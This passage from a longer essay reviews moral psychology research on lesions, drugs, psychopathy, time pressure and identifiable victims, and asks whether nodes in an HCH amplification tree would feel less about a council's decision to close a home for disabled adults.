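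Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked patients with ventromedial damage about failed attempts to harm, like the case of the sugar mistaken for arsenic. The patients largely ignored the intention and judged by the result, even treating a failed murder attempt as permissible. This may matter more for the council than the trolley findings do. The promise the council made when the residents moved in, like an intention, isn't an outcome, so someone who attends mainly to outcomes could overlook it.

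### Findings that do not fit

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who only wanted the most money would accept any offer above zero. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in 2007 that patients with ventromedial damage rejected more unfair offers than other people did.

Koenigs and colleagues think the two results are compatible. The patients' feelings are blunt in most circumstances, but direct frustration or provocation can make them irritable and angry. In the ultimatum game, the patient receives a real offer of money, while the dilemmas involve strangers in a story. So the damage seems to have weakened empathy and guilt, but not all moral emotions, and left a kind of anger badly controlled. That anger concerns what someone has done to the patient, so it is different from the indignation that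 might help the residents.

Some other brain injuries make people less utilitarian. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form memories and imagine scenes. The patients accepted fewer sacrifices than healthy people and had stronger bodily reactions during the task. Greene and Young call this surprising. If picturing the victim makes people refuse, those who struggle to imagine scenes should refuse less often. Jack van Honk and colleagues reported in 2022 that people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of a structure central to emotional learning, also made fewer utilitarian choices. So damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion doesn't reliably make people more utilitarian.

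The damaged region's normal function is also uncertain. Greene and Young cite work in healthy people in which amygdala activity tracked the emotional reaction to a harmful act, while the ventromedial region was most active when people had to weigh everything and reach a judgement. This suggests the patients may have trouble weighing a feeling against other considerations, as well as having the feeling. A healthy copy of Hugh at the top of the tree doesn't have this damage, but he may have little feeling to weigh.

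### Two drugs

Drugs can change healthy people's reactions for a few hours, which is closer to what might happen to a node. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave 24 volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the effect of serotonin, and compared it with a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. On citalopram, people were less willing to harm one person to save many, but only when the harm was personal. Siegel and Crockett (2013) explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that almost the whole effect came from volunteers who had scored high on a test of empathy.

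This experiment strengthened an aversion, so it shows what happens when people feel less only if weakening the aversion has the opposite effect. It may, since Greene and Young report that lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, made people more utilitarian. But citalopram made people less inclined to punish as well as more reluctant to harm, since they became less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. A change that protects the residents from harm could therefore also reduce anger on their behalf.

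The wording of the question also affects verdicts. Siegel and Crockett describe experiments by Pastötter and colleagues, who put people in a bad mood and then asked whether harming one person to save many was permissible. The bad mood made people more likely to say no. It also made them more likely to say no when asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one, an answer that favours the sacrifice. Negative feeling may partly push people to say no to whatever someone proposes. Ugazio and colleagues found that disgust made people less accepting of harmful acts and anger made them more accepting.

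The experimenters induced these moods, and the earlier evidence on smells and messy desks suggests that such effects are small. Still, the results suggest that the top node's question isn't neutral. Asked "Should the council close the home?", people may count their unease against closing. If they were asked instead whether the council may leave the screening programme unfunded, they could count the same unease in favour of closing, and losing it would then help the residents.

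The clearest surprise was that propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure and anxiety that reduces the bodily signs of emotional arousal, made people's judgements less utilitarian. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) had expected the opposite. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, they gave 40 people either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo, waited 90 minutes, and asked them to rate 20 dilemmas, 15 of them personal. The drug lowered people's heart rates. People who took it rated personal harms as less acceptable than the placebo group did, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The drug didn't change ratings of impersonal harms or people's statements about whether they would carry out the action themselves.

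People on propranolol were also more decisive. They gave a rating near the middle of the scale 29% of the time, compared with 41% for the placebo group, and unlike the placebo group, they didn't slow down on personal dilemmas. Terbeck and colleagues concluded that a racing heart probably doesn't make people reject personal harm. They thought the drug might have made people more averse to harming others, since it is known to reduce aggression. They also left open the possibility that guilt depends more on how people understand a situation than on how their bodies react to it.

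The study is small, and the two groups reported the same moods, so it isn't certain that people on propranolol felt less in the ordinary sense. Terbeck and Francis (2018) say in *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement* that later research found similar results. But *Psychopharmacology of moral and social judgments*, an Oxford thesis, reports that a drug that boosts noradrenaline didn't produce the opposite effect, as one might expect if verdicts simply followed the level of arousal. So a calm node could still be strongly opposed to harming the residents.

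### Cold personalities

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and little empathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 sets of results covering 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. If feeling were essential to moral judgement, psychopaths, the popular example of people without moral feeling, should have badly distorted judgement.

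A small relation across such a large sample probably deserves more weight than a large difference among six patients, at least as a guide to how much ordinary variation in feeling matters. The meta-analysis covers several kinds of moral judgement and compares people with more or less pronounced psychopathic traits, many of whom still have some moral feelings. People with these traits may also know what answer others expect and give it, and a node could do the same.

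Milder differences in emotion between people show the same pattern as the lesions. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) links accepting sacrifices to having less concern for others. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) draws a similar conclusion about alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions. Greene and Young mention that healthy people whose bodies react more strongly are less likely to make utilitarian judgements. This is hard to reconcile with the findings on propranolol unless the bodily reaction is a sign of the aversion and not its cause.

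### Two ways to accept a sacrifice

Someone might accept more sacrifices because they mind harm less or because they care more about the overall outcome, and their answers to ordinary dilemmas don't show which. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern* points out that people with greater working memory also tend to accept more sacrifices in personal dilemmas, and a good memory isn't usually thought to make people less empathetic.

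To deal with this, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a method called process dissociation to moral psychology in 2013. It uses pairs of dilemmas. In one, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, as when smothering the baby would save everyone in the cellar. In the other, the same harm isn't worth it, as when the soldiers would only steal some valuables. Concern for the overall outcome leads people to accept the harm in the first dilemma and reject it in the second, while aversion to harm leads them to reject it in both.

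The method assumes that a person facing a dilemma decides by the total outcome with probability *U*. If they don't, they refuse out of aversion to the harm with probability *D*, and otherwise they accept. In the version where the harm is worth it, they refuse only if they decide by aversion, and in the version where it isn't, they refuse if they decide by either aversion or the total outcome.

```
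R1 = refusals when the harm is worth it      = (1 − U) × D
R2 = refusals when the harm is not worth it  = U + (1 − U) × D

so   U = R2 − R1
and  D = R1 / (1 − U)
```

Here is an invented example with three versions of Hugh. At home, with plenty of time, he refuses 45% of harms that are worth it and 85% of those that aren't. His *U* is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40, and his *D* is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

| | Refuses when harm is worth it | Refuses when it isn't | U | D |
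|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh at home | 45% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Hugh, less averse to harm | 24% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hugh, keener on totals | 24% | 92% | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The last two versions of Hugh both accept 76% of worthwhile sacrifices, up from 55%, and they would score the same on an ordinary set of sacrificial dilemmas. But the Hugh who is less averse to harm cares no more about totals than he did at home, and he also accepts 36% of the harms that aren't worth it, up from 15%. A tree of such people would look more aggregative but be worse at choosing the larger total, because it would accept more harms that aren't worth it.

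Conway and Gawronski found that making people feel more empathy for the victim raised *D* and left *U* unchanged. When researchers in China used the method, people with high psychopathy scores accepted more sacrifices than people with low scores, and the two groups differed in *D* but not reliably in *U*. Based on brain scans, *Cold or calculating?* (2013) similarly attributed the willingness to push the stranger to weaker emotional aversion to harm. Greene and Young, though, cite work by Conway and colleagues in 2018 in which utilitarian answers reflected both less concern about causing harm and more concern for the greater good, so some people do accept sacrifices partly because they care about the greater good.

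The Iowa patients don't quite fit the model. If they had simply lost *D* and kept *U*, they should sometimes have accepted pointless harm, but they refused it in all eight easy cases. Those cases were extreme, and the patients could probably settle them with rules they already knew. The model leaves out rules that a person follows without feeling anything, such as the one the dutiful official follows when he keeps the home open.

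A refusal may also come from a general reluctance to act, which process dissociation counts as aversion to harm. A more recent method, the CNI model, separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* applied it to 443 people. According to a PsyPost news report, *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions*, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms and mostly more willing to act. Only fearless dominance went with greater sensitivity to consequences. For the council, doing nothing means keeping the home open, so people with a weaker preference for inaction would be more willing to close it even if they had never looked at the figures for screening.

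### Caring about everyone

Utilitarians approve of killing one person to save five. They also think a stranger's welfare counts as much as a friend's, and that people with money to spare should give much of it away. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues argue that these views reflect two separate dimensions of utilitarian thinking. Instrumental harm is readiness to harm someone for the greater good, and impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when this requires self-sacrifice. A person can score high on one and low on the other.

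They also found that people with more empathic concern tend to be less willing to do instrumental harm and tend to show more impartial beneficence. People with more psychopathic traits tend to show the reverse pattern. Greene and Young describe people who have donated a kidney to a stranger. On average, these donors have larger amygdalas that respond more strongly to frightened faces, so they seem to feel more than most people do.

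Sacrificial dilemmas measure almost nothing but acceptance of instrumental harm, so they can't show that people who feel less will care more about everyone. Greene and Young defend the dilemmas against Kahane's criticism, citing evidence that professional philosophers' answers follow the disagreement between consequentialists and deontologists. Even if that is true of philosophers, who have thought about their principles for years, it may tell us little about someone who accepts a sacrifice because it doesn't bother him.

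For the council, closing the home is the instrumental harm, and the people screening would save are the strangers who need impartial concern. If Hugh feels less inside the tree, he may mind less about moving the residents, but he may also care less about a future patient whose cancer nobody has found. If both concerns fall by half, the balance between them stays the same. The verdict shifts towards screening only if his concern for the residents depended more on feeling than his concern for the patients did. That is plausible here, because the residents have names and have written letters, but the reverse could be true in another case.

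### What a lesion can and cannot stand for

A healthy person who doesn't feel much for fifteen minutes is very different from someone with damage to the prefrontal cortex. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recall early descriptions of patients with damage to the lower prefrontal cortex who became apathetic, irritable and disinhibited, and whose jobs and relationships suffered. Any of those changes could affect an answer to a dilemma. Someone disinhibited might say yes to pushing the stranger because they don't have the thought that usually stops people from saying it. People with psychopathic traits differ from others more thoroughly, since they may have grown up without the feelings from which most people learn that hurting others is bad. Hugh had learned that long before he was copied into a tree.

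The patients in these experiments also differ from HCH nodes, because they read a vivid account of a harm but could not react to it normally, while a node can react normally but may never read the account. The closest parallel in this research may therefore be the original comparison between the footbridge and the switch, in which the same healthy people apparently felt less about the switch and accepted the sacrifice in it. That comparison only weakly supports the worry about the tree, because the footbridge case also involves physical force and uses the stranger's body, and people might reasonably think that these things matter.

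Christensen and Sutton raise a more general doubt about trolley cases in *Reflections on Emotions, Imagination, and Moral Reasoning*. Philosophers designed the cases to examine abstract theories, not to show how people think about moral problems in life. Christensen and Sutton contrast the artificial judgements in many experiments with decisions such as whether to put an elderly parent in a nursing home, which people think about at length and in a setting that means something to them. Deciding whether to close a home for disabled adults is much more like the nursing home decision. Feelings that come and go over weeks of reflection might affect such a decision in ways that can't be seen in a single answer on a screen.

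Even so, the kind of harm affected the answers of healthy people in these studies, who did not have weeks to deliberate. Participants in Terbeck and colleagues' experiment rated personal harms as less acceptable than impersonal ones, even though the placebo group took only about seven and a half seconds to rate a personal harm once the question appeared.

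## Are a few minutes too short for moral feeling?

If seven and a half seconds is long enough to react differently to a personal harm, at least some moral reactions need very little time, but others are slower. People recoil within seconds from the thought of pushing a man off a bridge. Understanding what leaving the home would mean for a particular resident takes minutes, because somebody has to read about her first. Guilt about signing the closure, or a change of heart about it, may take days. A node with 15 minutes has time to recoil and perhaps to understand one resident's situation, but it will have answered days before it might have second thoughts.

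### The first few seconds

Most experiments on time and moral judgement work on a scale of seconds, and the theory behind them predicts the opposite of the worry that members of an HCH tree have too little time for moral feeling. In Greene's dual-process account, the emotional reaction comes first, so hurried people should judge more emotionally than people with time to think, and should more often refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. If that's right, a tree of hurried copies of Hugh would be less likely to close the home than one Hugh who took his time.

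In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) tested the prediction on 67 psychology students in Basel. For each of ten dilemmas, the students spent a little under half a minute reading and then said whether the proposed act was morally right. Half had at most 8 seconds to answer, with a countdown on the screen, and took about 3 seconds on average. The other half had to wait three minutes before answering. Three dilemmas involved using force on someone as a means of saving others, such as throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. In these, the hurried students rejected the act 52% of the time and the others 31%.

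Hurry made no reliable difference when the harm was a side effect or was impersonal, like the harm from closing a home. So even the original results give little reason to expect that a few seconds more or less would change the council's verdict.

Suter and Hertwig ran a second experiment with 80 students and no deadline. They told half the students to answer quickly and intuitively and the other half to take as long as they liked. The quick group took about 4.5 seconds on average and refused 50% of the time in the same three dilemmas. The others took about 12 seconds and refused 32% of the time, almost the same rate as the students who had to wait three minutes. So if thinking does weaken a first reaction, most of the weakening seems to happen very early. By this standard, even a node with 90 seconds, the limit in most of Ought's sessions, isn't under much time pressure unless it has a lot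 to read.

Another 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They refused 31% of the time, the same rate as students who had spent the three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students weighed the dilemma unconsciously. Their initial aversion may instead have worn off during the task. The experiment didn't measure emotion, so it can't show which explanation is right. If aversion does wear off this way, a node might lose some of it just by working through its notes before answering.

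Giving people a second task also hinders careful thought. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2007), participants judged dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second and had no effect on the speed of the others. This is some evidence that approving of a sacrifice takes effort, but as Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of the dual-process theory, the extra task didn't reduce the number of sacrifices people accepted.

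### What larger experiments found

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. This deadline is looser than 8 seconds, but it apparently included reading time, and Suter and Hertwig's hurried students also took about half a minute per dilemma when reading is counted.

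| Experiment | Hurried group | Slower group | Accepted the sacrifice (hurried) | Accepted the sacrifice (slower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, forceful harm | 8 seconds to answer | 3-minute wait | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, forceful harm | told to be quick | no limit | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, footbridge | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, lifeboat | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | 46% | 51% |
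| Tinghög and colleagues, all four dilemmas | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | 49% | 45% |

On the footbridge, hurried people were more willing to push the stranger, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The lifeboat result leaned the other way, and across all four dilemmas the difference was not statistically significant. Tinghög and colleagues also gave 311 Swedish students mentally tiring tasks, such as remembering a seven-digit number, and again found no overall effect on their verdicts. Hurry also did not change how often people gave money to a charity instead of keeping it. In a separate session, a similar time limit made people more likely to get a simple probability puzzle wrong, so the deadline did affect thinking.

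Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, had participants give the first answer that came to mind and then answer again after thinking it over. By Quinlan and Cohen's account, people accepted the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases and refused both times in about 10%. In about 11% they refused at first and then accepted, as the dual-process account predicts. In the remaining 5% or so, they must have accepted at first and then refused. So most people who ended up accepting a sacrifice had accepted it from the start, and didn't need time to overcome a feeling against it.

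*Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a short commentary by supporters of the theory, argues that it gets much right but suggests dropping the idea that either response comes first. On this view, emotion could still be what makes people refuse, even if it doesn't come first. Cutting the time for each node in a tree from minutes to seconds would then not necessarily favour either the residents or the screening programme.

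Other results make it even harder to predict what a hurried node would do. Quinlan and Cohen discuss experiments by Trémolière and Bonnefon in which killing one person would save either 5 or 500. A demanding memory task made people less willing to kill one to save 5, but not to save 500. Critics have pointed out that the number saved affected people's answers only when they were hurried or distracted. If so, a top node short of time might be swayed more than usual by the size of C's figure for early deaths prevented.

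Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, found that a memory task made 102 students more willing to take an action that sacrificed one person to save five. The task had no such effect when saving the five meant letting somebody else act. In a second experiment, with 100 people, the task made participants more inclined to favour a group when characters such as military commanders could save it only by sacrificing members of their own family. These studies are small and conflict with the larger one by Tinghög and colleagues, but they lend some support to the worry about HCH.

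An experiment on sharing money points the other way, and its task is closer to what a council does than deciding whether to throw people off a boat. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports that 1,500 people recruited online were more likely to choose an equal division over a larger total when they had to decide quickly. An aggregative judge would choose the larger total. Hurrying didn't change the participants' views on transactions that many people find morally repugnant, so it doesn't seem to have made them more sensitive to every moral objection.

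These experiments don't support a general rule that hurry makes people warmer or colder. The original prediction would have reassured anyone worried that HCH would reach aggregative conclusions, but it hasn't held up well enough to rely on. People who answer quickly still often refuse to harm others, so a short time limit doesn't by itself remove a node's objection to harming people.

### Helping in a hurry

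Node A's task is more like noticing that someone needs help than refusing to harm someone. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 150 people in China 30 everyday situations in which helping a person in danger meant dropping an important task. People with no time limit said they would help in 34% of the situations. With a limit of 3 seconds this rose to 62%, and with 1.9 seconds to 69%.

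In a second experiment, they named the people in danger. Hurried participants still offered more help, but who needed the help mattered much more than how much time participants had. With no time limit, participants would help a friend 91% of the time and a stranger 19% of the time, and the tightest deadline raised the figure for strangers only to 35%. The residents are strangers to Hugh, so on these figures he would do more for them if he got to know them than if his time limit changed.

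The results deserve caution, because nobody had to give up anything real and one of the main effect sizes is about half of what the paper's test statistic implies. Hurried people may also act generously because they want to look good. In *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, 1,500 Americans answered a questionnaire that measures how far people present themselves in a good light, and those who had to answer quickly gave more socially desirable answers. So a hurried node might write that the residents' distress matters a great deal in order to sound like a decent person, and whoever reads its answer couldn't tell whether it had felt anything.

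Zhang and Huang's participants also read each situation at their own pace and were rushed only when deciding, and the text stated that somebody was in danger. Someone at a node with little time may first have to find the person in need, perhaps on page 40 of the council's file, and this kind of experiment can't show how often they would miss her.

### Compassion for someone who loses a home

The harm to the residents is mostly not physical. They would lose their rooms, their neighbours and the carers who know them, and some evidence suggests that people respond more slowly to this sort of suffering than to an injury. In *Neural correlates of admiration and compassion*, Immordino-Yang, McColl and colleagues (2009), including Antonio Damasio, whose work on brain damage came up earlier, scanned people's brains while using true stories to arouse compassion for physical pain, compassion for social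 or psychological pain, and two kinds of admiration.

Marziali's *Nobler Instincts Take Time*, a news article from their university, reports that the 13 volunteers took six to eight seconds to respond fully to stories of social pain. People can react to signs of physical pain in a fraction of a second. But once it began, the response to social pain lasted far longer than the response to physical pain. Immordino-Yang warned that if things happen too fast, "you may not ever fully experience emotions about other people's psychological states".

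Compassion for social pain probably takes longer to feel because you have to work out what the event means for the person, given the life they have had so far. As *Correlations between social-emotional feelings and anterior insula activity* explains, a reaction to somebody's injury is fairly automatic and doesn't require knowing much about them. But how bad it is to move from one room to another depends on who is moving and why the first room mattered to them.

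The six to eight seconds measure how long it takes to revive compassion for someone whose story one already knows. *Neural Basis of Moral Elevation Demonstrated through Inter-Subject Synchronization of Cortical Activity*, a later study of a related emotion, reports that the volunteers had watched full-length videos before they went into the scanner. Inside it they saw only reminders and tried to bring back the feeling they'd had earlier. An HCH node with 90 seconds or 15 minutes has enough time for that, but the earlier study doesn't show whether it has enough to feel compassion for someone whose story is new to it.

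A node that reads "Closing the home would force 12 disabled adults to move" has received something like the reminder without having seen the video. More seconds won't help much if it has nothing to remember, because it needs both the story and the time to take it in. The study is also small, and Damasio himself said his conclusions about how these emotions evolved would have to wait for other groups to replicate the work.

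### Twelve letters in fifteen minutes

How much of a story fits into a node's time budget depends on how fast people read. Suppose each of the 12 residents has written a 500-word letter, and Hugh reads 240 words a minute. In 90 seconds he can read 360 words, which is less than one letter. In 15 minutes he can read seven letters, but he has no time left to think about them or write an answer. Reading all 12 would take him 25 minutes. These numbers are invented, but the player in Ought's relay who spent a whole ten-minute turn reading one document had the same problem.

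Hugh can get round this with a bigger tree. He can give each letter to a different copy, who reads it in about two minutes and has 13 left to imagine the resident's life and describe it. Between them, the 12 copies spend three hours on the residents, possibly more than any councillor would. Each copy also has only one resident to think about, whereas someone reading 12 letters in a row may start to skim, and may feel less sympathy for the last resident than for the first.

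So a short budget for each node doesn't have to mean that the residents get little attention, but it does prevent any one person from getting to know them all. No copy reading the letters would notice that three residents mention the same carer, or that the woman in the second letter looks after the man in the ninth. A copy higher up might notice if the answers it receives happen to include these details, but the copies who wrote those answers had no reason to think the details important.

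### A week later

Some moral feelings depend on time passing as well as on information. A councillor might vote for the closure on Monday, sleep badly, and ask on Thursday to reopen the question, even if she has learned nothing new. Such guilt often comes after the decision, and it can correct a mistake only if the person who feels it still has a way to change the outcome.

The experiments described here can't show how often this happens or which verdict it favours. The longest wait in any of them was Suter and Hertwig's three minutes, and none included a follow-up the next day. Bago and De Neys did look for changes of mind, and found that about twice as many people changed from refusing to accepting as the other way round. But those people gave their second answer soon after their first, with no night in between to think about the person they had chosen to sacrifice. Changes of mind over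 a week may not follow the same pattern.

Suter and Hertwig mention one case in which people had hours, the sinking of the *Titanic*, which took nearly three. The crew's survival rate was 18% higher than the passengers', and the economists who studied the historical records think the crew used their better access to information and lifeboats to save themselves. One shipwreck can't separate the effect of having time from the effect of being crew, but it suggests that people can use extra time to look after their own interests as well as to grow more compassionate. HCH nodes, at least, aren't competing with one another to survive.

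### Give them longer, then

A defender of HCH could reply that fifteen minutes was only a convenient figure for experiments, and that the definition of HCH allows any amount of time. If moral feeling needs a day or even a month, nodes can have that long. A node with a month could read every letter, sleep on its answer, and change its mind before sending it. In the ideal version the wait doesn't matter, because the node above doesn't experience it.

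Longer time budgets add a lot of work when people have to produce real training examples. If a model needs 10,000 examples, producing them at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, which is less than two years of work for one person. At one eight-hour day each, they take 80,000 hours, or more than 40 years. A designer would probably keep most budgets short and save the long ones for a few nodes, such as the one at the top and those that deal with the people affected. That seems a sensible compromise, but somebody would have to recognise in advance which subquestions need feeling. "How strongly does the promise of a place for life bind a public body?" might need it, but it looks like a legal question and so could be given a short budget.

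Longer time budgets would also bring back the hidden state that Ought used short budgets to avoid. A designer who wants moral feelings that take time to develop will have to accept that some of what led to the verdict stays in a person's head, where the model can't learn from it.

More time would not necessarily produce more feeling either. If the original results on time pressure were right, more time would make people readier to accept some sacrifices, so giving nodes more time would make aggregative conclusions more likely. What people do with the time may also matter. Tinghög and colleagues cite an experiment by Paxton and colleagues in which people who first took a test of reflective thinking then judged dilemmas in a more utilitarian way. Nodes spend nearly all their time on analytical work, such as breaking up questions and checking answers. After a whole day of this, a node might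 be no more open to the residents' distress than after the first quarter of an hour.

However much time a copy of Hugh gets, he has no past closures of his own to regret. Every copy starts from the same point, so even if the tree has considered a thousand closures, the copy who gets the next one has never dealt with one before. A councillor who closed a home ten years ago may have met one of its residents since and regretted the decision, and she will bring that regret to the next vote. Hugh's copies could read a file of earlier cases, including what became of the people in them. They could learn from it that closures often turn out worse than expected, and they might even feel sorry about it, but they wouldn't have the discomfort of having made that mistake themselves.

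Having no memory of other cases also protects the nodes from becoming numb. In Marziali's article, the sociologist Manuel Castells says that people gradually become indifferent to suffering when the media turn it into an endless show. A social worker may become indifferent in the same way by her five-hundredth case, but a fresh copy of Hugh is always on his first. The real people who produce the training examples don't have this protection. They might answer dozens of subquestions a day, remember enough of them to become hardened, and never find out what happened to the people involved.

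## Does an abstract subquestion arouse less feeling than the whole case?

A copy of Hugh who has never dealt with a closure isn't numb, but he still needs something to react to. He might easily feel sorry for a woman after reading her letter, yet feel almost nothing when asked, as A1 is, how disabled adults usually fare after a move. If so, more time wouldn't help him, because the problem would be that the question is abstract.

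Nobody seems to have split a moral case into subquestions and measured what people felt about each one. The closest experiments compare appeals for one child with appeals based on statistics, and questions about a particular murderer with questions about people in general. Ought has also tested how much readers miss when they see a few short quotations instead of the whole text, though not with moral questions.

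### One girl or eleven million people

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and a few sentences about the hunger she faced. Others gave figures, such as the more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid immediately. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for people who read the figures. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

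This is weaker evidence than it looks that A1's question would arouse little feeling in Hugh, because people who read the figures did not report feeling reliably less upset, sympathetic or touched than people who read Rokia's story. Gifts seemed to follow feelings more closely among readers of the story (a correlation of 0.55) than among readers of the figures (0.39), but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, A1 might pity disabled adults in general as much as he would pity one of them, yet let the pity affect his answer less.

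About 60 other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. After the lesson, Rokia received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. People had become more consistent, but only by giving Rokia less. A Hugh who knows this research might do the same to the residents and think he is being fair.

A third experiment, with 159 people, is the hardest to reconcile with the worry about HCH. Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 and the figures alone $1.14, but the two together raised only $1.43. A councillor who spends a month on the closure is like someone who sees both, because she reads the residents' letters and the estimates for the screening programme. If figures weaken sympathy this much, keeping the case whole wouldn't protect the sympathy that a tree is supposed to lose. Node A might even feel more than the councillor,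 because he reads about the residents without seeing how many early deaths the money could prevent.

In a fourth experiment, 165 people answered a few questions before seeing the appeal. Some did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds, and others wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19 and the feeling group gave her $2.34. Both groups gave the statistical victims about $1.50. This supports the suspicion that a node might feel less for the residents after a day of checking sums. It also suggests that telling a node to consult its feelings won't do much if there is no one in the question to feel for.

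Small and colleagues did not conclude that careful thought always makes people callous. They describe an experiment by Linda Skitka and others on whether people with AIDS should get subsidised drugs. Participants distracted by another task gave less help to patients they blamed for their infection. Without the distraction, conservatives still gave those patients less, but liberals helped everyone equally. If Hugh's instinctive sympathy for disabled strangers is weak, an abstract question about what the council owes them could help them more than a photograph would.

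### What happened when others repeated it

The difference between $2.83 and $1.17 is much larger than the average effect found across experiments. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments on identified victims and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. Identification therefore accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. The largest experiments found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and found signs that journals had been more willing to publish positive results. After correcting for this, they estimated the correlation at 0.002.

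Maier and colleagues also ran their own version of the experiment with Rokia. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. In the original, identification accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts. In the replication, the estimate was zero, with an upper bound of 0.3%.

A related finding also failed to replicate. Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005) reported that identifying details mostly help when there is a single victim, and do little for a group of eight. If so, naming all 12 residents in one subquestion would have less effect than giving a node one resident's letter. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, identifying a single child did not increase what people would give, or how distressed or concerned they felt.

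Most of these experiments involved requests for donations, while the council is making policy. *The elusive power of the individual victim* measured support for policies as well as emotional responses and personal help. Earlier research had suggested that a single victim's story makes people more willing to give but less willing to support a policy. Its experiments found no reliable difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

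The effect may exist only in some people or some circumstances, and averages may hide it. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood, but not those in a good mood, gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones. Their emotional reactions to the victims followed the same pattern. If this is right, it would matter more in HCH than on a council, where some members are usually cheerful and others gloomy, because every copy of Hugh starts in the mood he was in when he was copied.

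### More distress, the same donation

These replications mostly measured what people gave. Experiments that measured feelings and gifts separately are more useful for understanding a node's state of mind. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people in total. In most of them, participants imagined that a kindergarten had asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Some read only the request. Others also saw a photograph of one girl, either alone or with a short story saying that she was called Laura, was four, and liked kindergarten because it had toys she didn't have at home.

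The photograph alone didn't change how people felt. Laura's story made them more distressed, by nearly half a standard deviation on one measure, but not reliably more sympathetic. Moche and colleagues then tried to strengthen the effect with 1,500 new participants. Those who saw the photograph, with or without the story, also had to vividly imagine a child who had hoped for a present and got none, including the child's expression and any sounds. They reported clearly more distress and a little more sympathy than people who had read the plain request, but didn't offer more money.

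Finally, Moche and colleagues switched to an appeal for a children's cancer hospital, using material that had produced the effect in earlier research. People were more distressed after reading a letter from the parents of a girl who had died than after reading general information about the hospital, but they offered less money.

| Cause | Detail about one child | Average gift without it | Average gift with it |
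|---|---|---|---|
| Famine relief (real money, up to $5) | photograph and description of Rokia | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Christmas presents (imaginary money) | photograph | $73 | $64 |
| Christmas presents (imaginary money) | photograph and Laura's story | $79 | $98 |
| Cancer treatment (imaginary money) | letter from bereaved parents | $71 | $56 |

The differences for the Christmas presents were not statistically significant. The result for the hospital was, but it may be due more to the appeal than to feeling, because the girl in the letter had already died and the money would go to other children.

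So there is some evidence that nodes given abstract subquestions feel less, but much less evidence that this changes their answers. Even the evidence about feeling has a weakness, because people who have just spent a few minutes picturing a disappointed child know what the experimenter expects them to say when asked whether they are sad. Nobody in these studies handed over any money, so people may also have named the sum they thought decent, whatever they felt.

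Moche and colleagues also asked some people what they would give to one child before asking what they would give to all 20. In the first study, this raised the average gift to the whole group from $47 to $90. In the study that measured people's feelings, it had no reliable effect on them. Breaking up a question can therefore make people more generous without making them feel more, at least when the same person answers both parts.

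### Anger at someone in particular

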